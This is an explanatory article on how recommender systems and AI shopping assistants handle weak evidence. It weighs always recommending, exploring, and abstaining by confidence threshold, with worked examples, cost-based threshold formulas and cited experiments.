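# Recommending under weak evidence: when an AI system should hold back, say it is unsure, or recommend nothing

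## What a recommendation is and when its evidence is weak

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items for a person from a larger set. Streaming services use recommender systems to suggest films and songs, online shops to suggest products, and social media sites to choose which posts appear first. Research on these systems goes back to the 1990s, and most of it has aimed at accuracy (Coscrato, 2024, *Uncertainty in Recommender Systems*). A smaller body of work examines how much to trust a given recommendation and what the system should show when it has little evidence.

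Suppose a customer who has never bought from an online shop asks its assistant for walking boots for a wide foot. The shop sells several dozen models. Its catalogue lists their prices, sizes, weights and star ratings, but has no information about width. Some of the boots may well fit her, but the assistant can't tell which from the shop's records.

### From a request to a list

The older type of recommender, still very common, works with scores. Coscrato divides the process into three steps. First, the system selects candidates, such as every walking boot in stock in the customer's size. It then gives each candidate a score that estimates how much the customer will like or need it. Finally, it sorts the candidates by score and shows the top N, where N is usually the number of slots on the page.

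The scores come from past behaviour: ratings where people leave them, otherwise clicks, views and purchases. Matrix factorisation, a method that became famous through a public contest to predict Netflix ratings, gives each user *u* a short list of numbers *p*ᵤ and each item *i* another list *q*ᵢ. The predicted rating is

F(u, i) = *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ

The dot product measures how well the two lists match, *b*ᵤ reflects how generously this user tends to rate, and *b*ᵢ reflects how highly users in general rate the item. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave. A new user has given no ratings, so *p*ᵤ carries no information about her, and the system can rank the boots only by their general appeal. Researchers call this a cold start, which means that the system has little or no data about a new user or item.

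A language model takes a request as text and returns its recommendation as text, which *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts with the scoring approach. In a simple arrangement, the prompt describes what the person liked before, lists the items on offer and asks the model to rank them. Commercial assistants use more sources of information. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT chooses products by considering structured data such as price and description, other third-party content, and responses the model generated before it considered any new search results. An answer about boots can therefore rest partly on the model's training rather than on a record of the boots in stock. In its announcement of the shopping feature, OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may make mistakes about details such as price and availability.

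### Why there is always a best item

Hou and colleagues write the scoring recommender's choice as

î = arg max f(u, i), taken over all items *i* in the candidate set

which means the item with the highest score. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member, so the formula returns something whenever the shop has at least one candidate. Three boots with scores of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85 come out in a certain order. Subtract 0.85 from each and they come out in the same order, with a winner at 0.06.

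Some training methods produce scores whose absolute level has no meaning. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a popular method for click and purchase data, models the probability that user *u* prefers item *i* to item *j* as σ(F(u, i) − F(u, j)), where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score for one user doesn't change the fit to the data. Ranking scores therefore make poor probabilities. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) attributes the mismatch between scores and actual likelihoods to the emphasis on relative order, and *MLPlatt* (2026) notes that ranking models typically do not output probabilities.

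Most lists have a fixed length, which makes the problem worse. *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page with five slots and a user for whom the system has found only three relevant items, so irrelevant items fill the last two slots. *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations* (Shani, Rokach and colleagues) uses the term "weak recommendation" for an item whose suitability is in doubt, and attributes such items to the requirement to show N items on every page view.

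A language model could in principle answer that nothing suits, but many set-ups rule this out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a person's history and twenty candidates, and asked for a ranking. They got one every time, partly because their software repaired malformed answers, appending the missing items to 337 of Llama's 45,163 rankings. Yet on the 4,000 requests with full information, 46.1 per cent of Llama's rankings followed the order in which the prompt listed the candidates, or its reverse. Qwen copied the listed order in 48.9 per cent of cases. On news stories, Llama ranked the item the person had clicked in its top ten 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random shuffle.

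Larger models may do much better than these two, but a prompt that demands a ranking would still produce a forced output. A forced output is one that names a recommendation because the format, training or scoring leaves no other option.

### Score and confidence

Confidence is the system's assessment of how likely its estimate or answer is to be right, and it is different from the score. Shani and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts three stars for one film with 99 per cent confidence and five stars for another with 10 per cent confidence.

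Suppose one pair of boots has a predicted 4.5 stars that rests on two ratings, and another has 4.2 stars that rest on two hundred. A system that sorts by score puts the barely rated pair on top. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*, offer a way to write both quantities down. They model a preference as a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, and describe it by its mean μ and a sample size ν, which serves as the measure of confidence. The variance works out as

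μ(1 − μ) / (ν + 1)

On a scale from one to five stars, 4.5 corresponds to μ = 0.875 and 4.2 to μ = 0.8. As a rough illustration, let ν be the number of ratings (the published method learns ν instead of counting). The standard deviation is then about 0.76 stars for the boots with two ratings and 0.11 for those with two hundred. If a cautious shop ranked by the mean minus one standard deviation, the boots with two ratings would score 3.74 and the others 4.09, which reverses the order. Knyazev and Oosterhuis point out that most widely used recommenders supply the prediction without any such measure of doubt.

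Even a score that is a proportion can mislead. A news site may recommend story *j* to readers of story *i* according to the share of *i*'s readers who also viewed *j*. Shani and colleagues accept that share as a measure of confidence, and it works well enough when *i* has many readers. But if only two people have read *i* and both also viewed *j*, the share is 1, higher than for a pair of stories where 150 of 200 readers did the same. Shani and colleagues also describe a view that ties confidence to the amount of evidence behind a prediction, and this measure is much safer when a story has few readers.

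Even a large number of ratings can be weak evidence for a particular request. If nine hundred buyers give a boot an average of 4.7 stars, that is excellent evidence that buyers like it, but no evidence that it fits a wide foot, because the shop never recorded buyers' foot widths. A system that measures confidence in general popularity will report high confidence even when the customer needs a wide fit.

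A stated confidence also has to be accurate. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, or, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define it, the alignment of predicted probabilities with true outcome frequencies. Of all the boots that an assistant recommends with 70 per cent confidence, about seventy in a hundred should turn out to fit. In symbols:

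P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p the system states

An assistant can be calibrated without being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If 30 per cent of a shop's recommendations succeed, an assistant that attaches "30 per cent" to every one is perfectly calibrated. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration from selective prediction, which concerns how the error rate changes as one discards the most uncertain cases.

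A system that holds back when evidence is weak needs a threshold, the confidence level below which it does not make a plain recommendation. Below the threshold, the system may abstain, which means it declines to recommend for one item, one request or one user. The page then needs a fallback, such as a list of popular items, to show in place of the withheld recommendation. Designers can also define a low-confidence state, an output for weak evidence such as a tentative suggestion, a question to the customer or a plain "no recommendation".

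Abstention lowers coverage, the share of users, items or requests for which the system still recommends something. Coscrato also applies coverage to single lists, so a page with ten slots and only four boots above the threshold has a coverage of 40 per cent. The choice of share matters because a popularity list reaches every user but recommends only a small part of the catalogue.

### Where weak evidence comes from

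More data would remove some doubts but not others. The first kind is called epistemic uncertainty, which *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) attributes to a model's lack of knowledge, and the second is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Uncertainty about a boot's width is epistemic, because someone could measure it. Whether the customer will like the boots after a month is partly aleatoric, because people vary from day to day. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026) adds that some uncertainty reflects the real diversity of a person's interests. Someone who reads both crime novels and cookery books may pick up either next, however long a history the bookshop holds. Asking a question or measuring the stock is worthwhile when knowledge can remove the doubt; otherwise, a system can at best state the odds correctly.

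The most common cause of weak evidence is a lack of data. Catalogues are so large that any user has interacted with only a tiny fraction of the items, and some users have interacted with almost none. Items can also have little data, especially if they are niche or new. In the news data that Wu and colleagues used, 870 of the test cases had a little-read story as the right answer, and 856 of those stories had no earlier clicks. Coscrato also describes how systems that learn from clicks and purchases usually treat an item the user never interacted with as unwanted, when the user may never have seen it.

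Evidence can also be plentiful but contradictory. Coscrato cites work in which people who rated the same items again often gave different ratings, and lists mistaken clicks and malicious ratings among the sources of noise. Sincere ratings can also conflict because people disagree. If half of two hundred buyers give a boot five stars and the other half give it one, the average of three stars is well supported but matches no buyer's opinion.

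People's tastes and circumstances also change. A customer who bought trail-running shoes for years may have had an operation on her foot, and her old purchases would then favour the wrong item. A result from Wu and colleagues may be relevant here. When they cut each person's book history from as many as fifty items to the latest ten or fewer, and excluded rankings that only echoed the prompt, Llama's ranking quality rose from 0.508 to between 0.556 and 0.599, where the maximum is 1. They take this as a sign that recent choices are predictive. But the shorter prompt may have been easier for a small model to process, and the news and film data showed no such gain.

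Sometimes no item meets the request. The system may then have very good evidence against every candidate and none for recommending any of them. Shani and colleagues consider it clear that a system confident that an item is irrelevant will not recommend it, but this holds only where the list is allowed to be short.

A near tie between good options is harmless, though it is easy to mistake for any of these. Suppose the shop did record widths, and two wide boots had a 90 and an 89 per cent chance of pleasing the customer. The system would have almost no ground for ranking one above the other, but she would lose almost nothing either way. Now suppose the best boot had a 30 per cent chance and the runner-up 10. The best boot would be clearly ahead, but it would probably still disappoint her. The gap between the top two is therefore a poor measure of weak evidence. It can be worse in language models,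 because the probabilities that a model assigns to the candidates must sum to one, so two equally good boots get about half each whether they are excellent or hopeless. Wu and colleagues tested whether this gap could identify failed rankings. For Llama, it reached 0.519 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Most of the other signals they tried did little better on that model, so near ties cannot fully explain the poor result.

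The customer who asked for wide boots is new and the catalogue doesn't list width, so the shop can't tell whether it has no suitable pairs or a dozen. This is a different problem from a near tie. A scoring system will still rank the boots, and an assistant that writes in prose can produce a fluent paragraph recommending whichever pair ranks first.

Designers disagree about whether the assistant should do anything different, and if so, what. Some think it should always return something, because its best guess is more useful to the customer than an empty page. Others think it should show nothing or a fallback when its confidence falls below the threshold. Still others think it should give a graded answer, offering the boots as a tentative choice and telling the customer that the shop has no data on their width.

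## The case for always recommending something

A streaming service that has little data about a viewer can still list ten films for her evening. The worst outcome is likely that she reads the titles, likes none of them and scrolls on. Recommending nothing would save her a few seconds but wouldn't help her find a film.

A list can be useful even when every recommendation on it is weak. Suppose each of the ten films has only a 10 per cent chance of appealing to her. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one film appeals is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Films on a list often resemble one another, so the real figure will usually be lower. A service that withheld every film with less than an even chance would show her nothing. She also makes the final choice, using information the service lacks, such as what she saw last week and whether she is in the mood for a comedy.

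### Learning from uncertain recommendations

Recommendations made on weak evidence also produce the data that later recommendations need, because people can only click on or rate what they see. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of such data at Pinterest, where over half a billion people browse images and products. The site's ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for new posts, so it showed those posts less often. The next model then had even fewer examples of them to train on.

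Researchers call it exploration when a system deliberately shows items it is unsure of, and exploitation when it shows whatever looks best on present evidence. The simplest way to explore is to set aside a small share of traffic and show those visitors random items, a method that *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes for news sites. An upper-confidence-bound rule is more selective. It ranks items by

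score + bonus for uncertainty

so an item can reach the top either because people like it or because the system knows little about it. Pinterest uses a simple version in which the bonus depends on the number of impressions, meaning the number of times the site has shown the item:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions)

The designer chooses α, which sets how strongly the system explores, and β, which sets how fast the bonus shrinks. Suppose a shop uses this rule with α = 0.5 and β = 1 to choose which of two boots to show at the top of its page, and scores each boot by its click rate.

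| | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar boot | 399 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| New boot | 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.350 |

The familiar boot has the better click rate, but the rule shows the new one. If the new boot keeps a click rate of 0.25, its bonus shrinks, and after 20 more showings the familiar boot ranks first again. Over those 20 showings, the shop gets about one click fewer than it would have by showing the familiar boot.

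The possible gain is much larger. A boot with a true click rate of 0.35 would get six clicks or fewer in its first 24 showings about one time in five, so the new boot may be better despite its early result. If its true rate is 0.35, showing it to the next 10,000 visitors would bring in about 500 extra clicks. A shop that always showed the boot with the higher rate so far would stop showing the new one after 24 showings and never find out whether it was better.

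The textbook version of the rule uses a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where *n* is the number of times the system has shown the item and *t* is the total number of recommendations so far. *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms* (2014) applies this version to ratings. With the figures in the table, it would add 0.71 to the new boot and 0.17 to the familiar one, a much stronger push to explore. *REWEAVE* (2026), which uses the same rule to choose routes through a search index, notes that four times as many observations halve the bonus for a given *t*. If an item is not shown, its bonus rises slowly as *t* grows, so the system eventually shows it again.

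Counting impressions is a crude way to measure uncertainty, because it overstates the uncertainty about a new boot that is almost identical to a familiar one. Pinterest also tried giving a larger bonus to cases unlike those in its data, comparing them by the internal descriptions a neural network had learned. In live tests on one part of the site, the impression-based bonus raised engagement with little-explored posts by 3.12 per cent, and the second method raised it by a further 5.32 per cent.

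Exploration can still look like a bad idea in an ordinary live test, where half the users get the new system, which explores, and half get the old one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that such tests often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. One reason is that both groups share a catalogue, so if users of the new system discover a good video, the old system also learns about it and recommends it to the comparison group.

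Su and colleagues at Google therefore divided both the users and the videos on a short-video platform into groups, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. One group's system reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to those slots once it had enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards. In the exploring group, 119.4 per cent more videos passed 100 further positive responses within a week. Over three months, about 50 per cent more passed thresholds between ten thousand and ten million, so exploration found future hits as well as minor successes.

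It is harder to show that users benefited. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues removed random parts of the catalogue and found that the number of satisfied daily users fell, and that the loss grew over time. They infer that a larger pool of discovered videos will satisfy users more, though they caution that the gains may level off. A six-week test of a ranking system that explored based on how uncertain its estimates were provides more direct support. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and users responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics.

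Pinterest measured the value of new posts by hiding all of them from one group of users and removing an equal number of random posts for everyone else. The short-term losses from exploration were smaller than the long-term gains from people returning. But Pinterest had also corrected its models' bias against new posts, which Gudmundsson and colleagues say reduces the need for deliberate exploration. The overall gains therefore can't all be credited to the uncertainty bonus.

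These experiments compared uncertain items with safer ones, not with empty slots. They are good evidence against showing only what the system is sure of, but they don't show that a platform must take risks in every slot. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a test with one slot dedicated to new material, in which people consumed more new material with only a minor effect on short-term engagement.

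The people who put up with exploration may also differ from those who benefit. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* finds that more exploration can slightly reduce users' satisfaction while encouraging creators to produce more. One viewer sits through a dull video so that later viewers don't have to. That seems fair when each viewer loses only a few seconds and everyone takes a turn.

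### How many uncertain recommendations are unavoidable

In *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, Karzand and Bresler (2025) work out how much of this loss no system can avoid. In their mathematical model, every user receives one item at each step and answers "like" or "dislike", and the system may never show a user the same item twice. Each user and each item has a hidden type. For each pair of user type and item type, a fair coin toss decides whether all users of that type like or dislike all items of that type. The system sees no descriptions of users or items, so it can learn only from users' answers.

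Karzand and Bresler call a recommendation "bad", or uncertain, if the evidence available when it is made gives little confidence that the user will like it. Their informal definition puts the probability of a like close to or below a constant such as 1/3. Their proof only requires the probability of a dislike to be at least 1/3, so the probability of a like can be as high as 2/3. "Bad" describes the evidence, so the user may well like a bad recommendation.

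They identify four situations in which a recommendation is necessarily bad:

- The system has too few ratings to work out the type of either the user or the item.
- It knows the user's type but not the item's, and nobody of the user's type has tried this item.
- It knows the item's type but not the user's, and the user hasn't tried any item of that type.
- It knows both types, but nobody of the user's type has tried an item of that type.

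In the last case, the system can classify both the user and the item, but its recommendation is still a coin toss until somebody tries that type of item. Identifying users also requires trying items, because the system can match people by taste only after they have rated enough different things. The number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of user types. With 1,024 types, it is about ten per user, ignoring constant factors, and doubling the number of types adds only one more. The system can instead begin by grouping items, which is work that all the users share. Karzand and Bresler prove that no method can make the cold start much shorter than the faster of these two approaches does.

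The measure of failure in the model is regret, the expected number of disliked recommendations per user. For *N* users and *T* steps, they show that

regret(T) ≥ E[bad(T)] / (3N) − T / (12N)

where E[bad(T)] is the expected number of bad recommendations across all users. The second term is tiny when there are many users. If each user has to receive twelve uncertain recommendations, then at least about four of them will disappoint.

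At first, regret grows about as fast as the number of recommendations. Its growth slows once the system has learned something, and in one phase four times as many recommendations only double the regret. Regret never stops growing, because the ban on repeats forces the system to keep introducing new items. Even so, the best method explores sparingly. When time is short, it leaves some combinations of users and items untried, because learning about them would add more regret than it would prevent.

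This is a strong argument for tolerating some uncertain recommendations, but it can't settle whether to withhold others, because the model has no option to abstain. If it had one, a system that never recommended anything would have zero regret despite being useless. The model also leaves out product descriptions. A shop that recorded its boots' widths could avoid some of the trial and error, and asking the customer a question can sometimes replace a trial.

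### Who loses when a system holds back

Confidence usually grows with the amount of data, so a single confidence threshold excludes new users and little-known items most often. Suppose a fifth of a shop's customers are new, and the shop withholds recommendations from half of them and from none of its regular customers. Its coverage is 90 per cent overall but 50 per cent for new customers. Customers who see no recommendations also give the shop no responses to learn from, so it may still know too little to recommend anything on their next visit.

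New items have the same problem, and missing data can make them look worse than they are. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that some of the descriptive data Pinterest's models relied on wasn't available immediately after someone uploaded a post. A simple default value could heavily penalise new posts, so the researchers filled the gap with random values typical of the whole collection.

They also gave new posts a reasonable starting estimate. A separate model predicts an engagement rate α from the content of the post and from outside information, and the system combines it with the responses so far:

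estimate = (αN + e) / (N + n)

Here α is a predicted rate, not the exploration setting from the earlier formula; *e* is the number of positive responses, *n* is the number of impressions, and *N* is the weight given to the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 with a weight of 50, and five of the first ten people respond. The estimate rises to 0.25, well below the observed rate of 0.5. This lets a new post compete from its first day without being ranked at the top because of a few lucky clicks.

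The number of successful content providers on Pinterest, meaning those whose posts drew more than a set share of engagement, rose by 99 per cent in a year. The rise reflects all the changes together, but it suggests how much newcomers can gain when a system stops penalising them for a short record.

But new users may not want to test new items. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) converts ranking scores into probabilities that a user will like each item. In one dataset, one user's top five items all have high probabilities, while another user's top five all have low ones. The paper suggests asking the second user for feedback instead, because poor recommendations can drive people off a platform.

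A system that always recommends something can also treat uncertainty differently for different people. Suppose one film has a predicted 3.8 stars, give or take 0.1, and another has 3.6 stars, give or take 0.6. For a regular viewer, the service could add half the uncertainty to each score, giving 3.85 and 3.9, and show the less certain film. For someone who visits rarely, it could subtract the same amount, giving 3.75 and 3.3, and show the safer one. The regular viewer will be back to benefit from what the service learns, while the occasional visitor may judge it on a single evening. Both get a recommendation, but the service learns less about occasional visitors, the people it has the least data on, when it is cautious with them.

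### Popular items as a fallback

The usual fallback, a list of popular items, requires no data about the user. A service can show it to every new user and replace it with personal recommendations as it collects data.

A popularity list serves people with mainstream tastes best. In the economic model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, a popular title is the default recommendation, and recommending any title makes people more likely to choose it. Suppose a viewer values her ideal film at 6 and the current hit at 5, and a recommendation adds 2 to a film's appeal. If the service recommends the hit, its appeal rises to 7, and she watches it instead of the film she would have liked more. Better personal recommendations direct viewers like her to the titles that suit them best. A fallback can therefore leave her worse off without her or the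 service noticing, because she did watch something and may have enjoyed it.

Popularity lists can also strengthen the feedback loop that exploration is meant to break. They bring more clicks to items that already have plenty, and a system learns little about a person from a click on a hit that almost everybody likes.

Whether an unlabelled fallback is honest depends on what the page leads people to believe. "Popular this week" accurately describes a popularity list, but "Chosen for you" implies a personal connection that doesn't exist. A defender could reply that people expect little from a row of film posters and take any heading to mean roughly "you might like these". That is plausible for a home page that someone opens without asking for anything in particular.

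The case for always recommending something is much less plausible after a specific request. If a customer asks for boots for a wide foot and the assistant returns the shop's three best-sellers, she will reasonably assume that someone or something has checked the width. The answer is misleading even though each boot may be excellent. The shop can still show the list if it adds a short, accurate label, such as "our best-selling walking boots".

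### Expensive, hidden and permanent mistakes

The case for always recommending something depends on mistakes being minor, easy to notice and easy to undo. Recommending a dull film meets all three conditions, since the viewer knows within minutes that she is bored and can stop watching.

Medicines may meet none of these conditions. If a pharmacy's website recommends a cough remedy that interacts with another drug the buyer takes, the harm may be serious and permanent, and it may appear days later, when she no longer connects it with the remedy. A loan recommended by a website can cost the borrower money for years, and she may never see a cheaper one that the site left out. Being free to ignore the recommendation doesn't help either customer much, because each went to the site for a judgement she couldn't easily make herself.

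The learning argument weakens in these cases too. A shop that explores by recommending different bicycle helmets learns which ones people click on and buy, but those responses reflect colour, price and comfort. Few buyers find out how well a helmet protects them, because that takes an accident. An uncertainty bonus would keep putting untested helmets in front of customers without teaching the shop anything about safety. In Karzand and Bresler's model, by contrast, every user reports immediately and correctly whether an item was good.

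Pinterest limits exploration even where mistakes do little harm. In its search results, where people have asked for something specific, a post must reach a minimum relevance to qualify for the uncertainty bonus, and the bonus grows with relevance. A search for hiking boots may give extra exposure to an obscure post about boots, but not to one about curtains.

A bad recommendation for wide-fit boots does more harm than one for a film and less than one for a helmet. If the boots pinch, the customer will notice within minutes, and she can usually return them if she pays the postage and waits a few days. If the shop records which pairs are returned as too narrow, it could learn from a handful of uncertain sales which models suit wide feet, which it would never learn from clicks. But if an assistant names only one pair, and that pair has a one-in-ten chance of fitting, the customer has no other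 pairs to look through, as she would with a list of ten.

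## The case for withholding weak recommendations

If an assistant recommends boots that have a one-in-ten chance of fitting, the customer will probably return them and still need a pair. She might have gone straight to a shop that measures feet if the assistant had recommended nothing.

Withholding weak recommendations also makes the remaining ones more informative. When an assistant recommends a product for every request, the customer learns only that the product ranked first. If the assistant recommends one only when the chance of a good fit is above 70 per cent, and its estimates are accurate, she can infer that the product will probably be a good fit.

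The theory behind this position comes from research on machines that classify things, such as printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for deciding when such a machine should decline to classify, an ability researchers call a reject option. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) explain in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the machine accepts the most probable class only if its probability reaches a threshold. Rejected cases typically go to a slower procedure, such as classification by hand. The rule is still a standard starting point, for instance in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), which deals with forecasting systems that can abstain.

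### How the stakes set the threshold

Suppose a recommendation brings a benefit *B* if it is right and a cost *C* if it is wrong, while abstaining costs *A*. If the recommendation has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

pB − (1 − p)C

and the value of abstaining is −A. The system should recommend when the first is greater than the second:

pB − (1 − p)C > −A

p(B + C) > C − A

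p > (C − A) / (B + C)

In a shop that doesn't accept returns, boots that fit might be worth 1 to the customer, boots that pinch −4, and no recommendation −0.5, because she then has to look elsewhere. The assistant should recommend a pair only if the chance that it fits is above (4 − 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.70. At a 60 per cent chance, recommending is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is worse than the −0.5 from no recommendation. At 80 per cent, it is worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the assistant should recommend the boots even though the customer gains nothing on average.

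If the penalty for a mistake falls to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes (0.2 − 0.5) / 1.2 = −0.25. Probabilities can't be negative, so the system should always recommend something. This holds whenever a mistake is no worse than an empty answer, which is roughly the case for a film service in ordinary use.

| | Benefit if right (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Cost of abstaining (A) | Threshold |
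|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film for the evening | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | None: always recommend |
| Boots the customer can return | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Boots she can't return | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Remedy that may interact with another drug | 1 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.985 |

These values are illustrative, but the threshold can vary widely even when the evidence stays the same. Returnable boots are worth recommending at a 30 per cent chance of fitting, but not at 10 per cent. People who disagree about withholding in general may be thinking of different rows of the table.

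The loss from abstaining, *A*, is the easiest of the three to overlook. It depends on the fallback and can be negative. If the shop can pass the customer to an assistant who will measure her feet, and that is worth 0.5 to her, then *A* is −0.5 and the threshold for recommending non-returnable boots rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A good fallback justifies withholding more often. Exploration is a reason to recommend more often, because a system that holds back doesn't learn from the customer's response.

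The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. A shop earns its margin on every pair that customers keep and may lose little on a return, so it would calculate a much lower threshold than the customer would.

Much of the literature uses a simpler version, in which a right answer brings no benefit and a wrong one brings a loss of 1, so the threshold is 1 − A. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where only probabilities above 0.8 are accepted. A true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, so a system can apply the rule well with fairly crude probabilities, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

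The formula treats each recommendation separately, which is only partly right for lists. A customer who needs one pair of boots gains very little from a second pair that fits. The fifth pair on a list may therefore need a higher threshold than the first, even if she can dismiss a wrong entry at a glance.

### Targets in place of costs

Designers often can't measure all three losses in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't require this. A designer can set a maximum error rate for the accepted cases and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system takes the best available answer, estimates its expected loss, and accepts it if the loss is below a limit that each approach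 finds differently.

Suppose a shop gets five kinds of request in equal numbers, and its best recommendation for each kind has a 5, 15, 25, 40 or 70 per cent risk of being wrong. If it answers every request, 31 per cent of its recommendations will be wrong. The shop decides to limit that to 20 per cent. Answering only the first three kinds gives an average error rate of 15 per cent, and adding all of the fourth raises it to just over 21 per cent. The best policy is to answer all requests of the first three kinds and a random three-quarters of the fourth, which gives exactly 20 per cent.

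Customers with the fourth kind of request face a 40 per cent risk, twice the shop's target, because the target applies only to the average risk, which the easy requests keep down. A shop that wants to protect each customer needs to limit the risk for each request as well.

Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In the example, admitting all requests of the fourth kind adds another fifth of the total, and 40 per cent of those go wrong, so mistakes rise by 8 per cent of all requests. If its probabilities are accurate, the shop could make the same calculation for any threshold without waiting for complaints.

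Estimated probabilities of success are usually inaccurate, and Fumera and colleagues show that a single threshold is then no longer the best choice. Suppose an assistant overestimates the chance of success by ten points for new boots and underestimates it by ten points for familiar ones. To recommend only boots with at least a 0.70 chance of success, it must require an estimate of 0.80 for new boots and 0.60 for familiar ones. Fumera and colleagues tried separate thresholds for five types of farmland in aerial and radar images, and accuracy was higher than with a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20 per cent. But they chose the thresholds on the same test images they used to measure the improvement, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

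*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of cases to reject, ambiguous and novel. A case is ambiguous if the model can't determine the right answer from the information it uses, perhaps because an important attribute is missing. The wide-fit request is ambiguous. A case is novel if it is very unlike anything in the training data. A model can answer a novel case confidently because its training data lacked the examples that would have corrected it, so a filter for ambiguity may let novel cases through.

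Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish filters that run before the model from filters that use the model's output. For example, a shop could decline any request that mentions an attribute its catalogue doesn't record, before the model scores any boots. This kind of filter takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it can't catch the model's poor predictions when the catalogue has the right fields.

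### Filters in a film recommender

*Exploiting recommendation confidence in decision-aware recommender systems* (Mesas and Bellogín, 2020) argues that a bad recommendation can reduce people's confidence in a system, so it is sometimes better to leave a slot in a recommendation list empty. The paper calls a recommender "decision-aware" if it decides for each item whether to recommend it, and tests three filters.

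The simplest filter removes items with a low predicted rating. On a scale from one to five stars, for example, the system might drop any film with a predicted rating below three. This filter works with any recommender that predicts ratings.

The second filter counts the ratings behind a prediction. It applies to nearest-neighbour recommenders, which find the *k* users whose ratings most resemble those of user *u* and average their ratings of item *i*, giving more weight to the most similar people:

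predicted rating = Σ (w × r) / Σ |w|

Here *r* is a neighbour's rating of the item and *w* is that neighbour's similarity to the user. Most neighbours haven't rated most films, so one prediction may average forty ratings while another may repeat the only rating available. The filter drops an item unless at least *n* neighbours have rated it.

The third filter drops items whose predicted rating is too uncertain, as measured by its standard deviation. To get the standard deviation, Mesas and Bellogín used a version of matrix factorisation that learns a probability distribution for each user and item instead of a fixed list of numbers. They also tried the filter on the nearest-neighbour recommender, where they calculated the standard deviation from the neighbours' ratings.

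They used three public datasets: MovieLens-100K, with 100,000 ratings by 943 people of 1,681 films; MovieLens-1M, with about a million ratings by 6,040 people of 3,883 films; and Jester, with 1.7 million ratings by 59,132 people of 150 jokes. They held out part of each dataset as a test set and asked the recommender for up to ten items per person. An item counted as correct if the person had rated it in the test set. Precision is the number of correct items divided by ten, so an empty slot lowers it as much as a wrong item does. It is averaged over the people who received at least one recommendation.

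The table gives their results for the uncertainty ceiling on MovieLens-100K. The last column multiplies precision by coverage to estimate how many right items 1,000 people would receive in total.

| Ceiling | Precision | People with at least one recommendation | Share of films recommended to anyone | Right items per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 100% | 22.7% | 930 |
| 0.92 | 0.156 | 100% | 26.0% | 1,560 |
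| 0.88 | 0.181 | 95.6% | 22.2% | 1,730 |
| 0.86 | 0.214 | 80.9% | 19.6% | 1,731 |
| 0.84 | 0.283 | 59.0% | 15.1% | 1,670 |
| 0.82 | 0.326 | 28.2% | 9.1% | 919 |

The strictest ceiling multiplied precision by 3.5, but almost three-quarters of the people received no recommendations. The group as a whole still received about as many correct recommendations as with no filter, while incorrect ones fell from about 9,070 per 1,000 people to at most 1,900.

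A ceiling of 0.86 looks like a better compromise for films. Compared with no filter, it nearly doubles the number of right items and removes at least 2,700 wrong ones, though 191 people in every 1,000 get no recommendations. Tightening the ceiling to 0.82 removes about 810 right items and roughly 4,500 wrong ones. By Chow's reasoning, that is worthwhile only if a wrong item does at least about 18% as much harm as a right one does good. This threshold doesn't include the harm to another 527 people who would get no recommendations.

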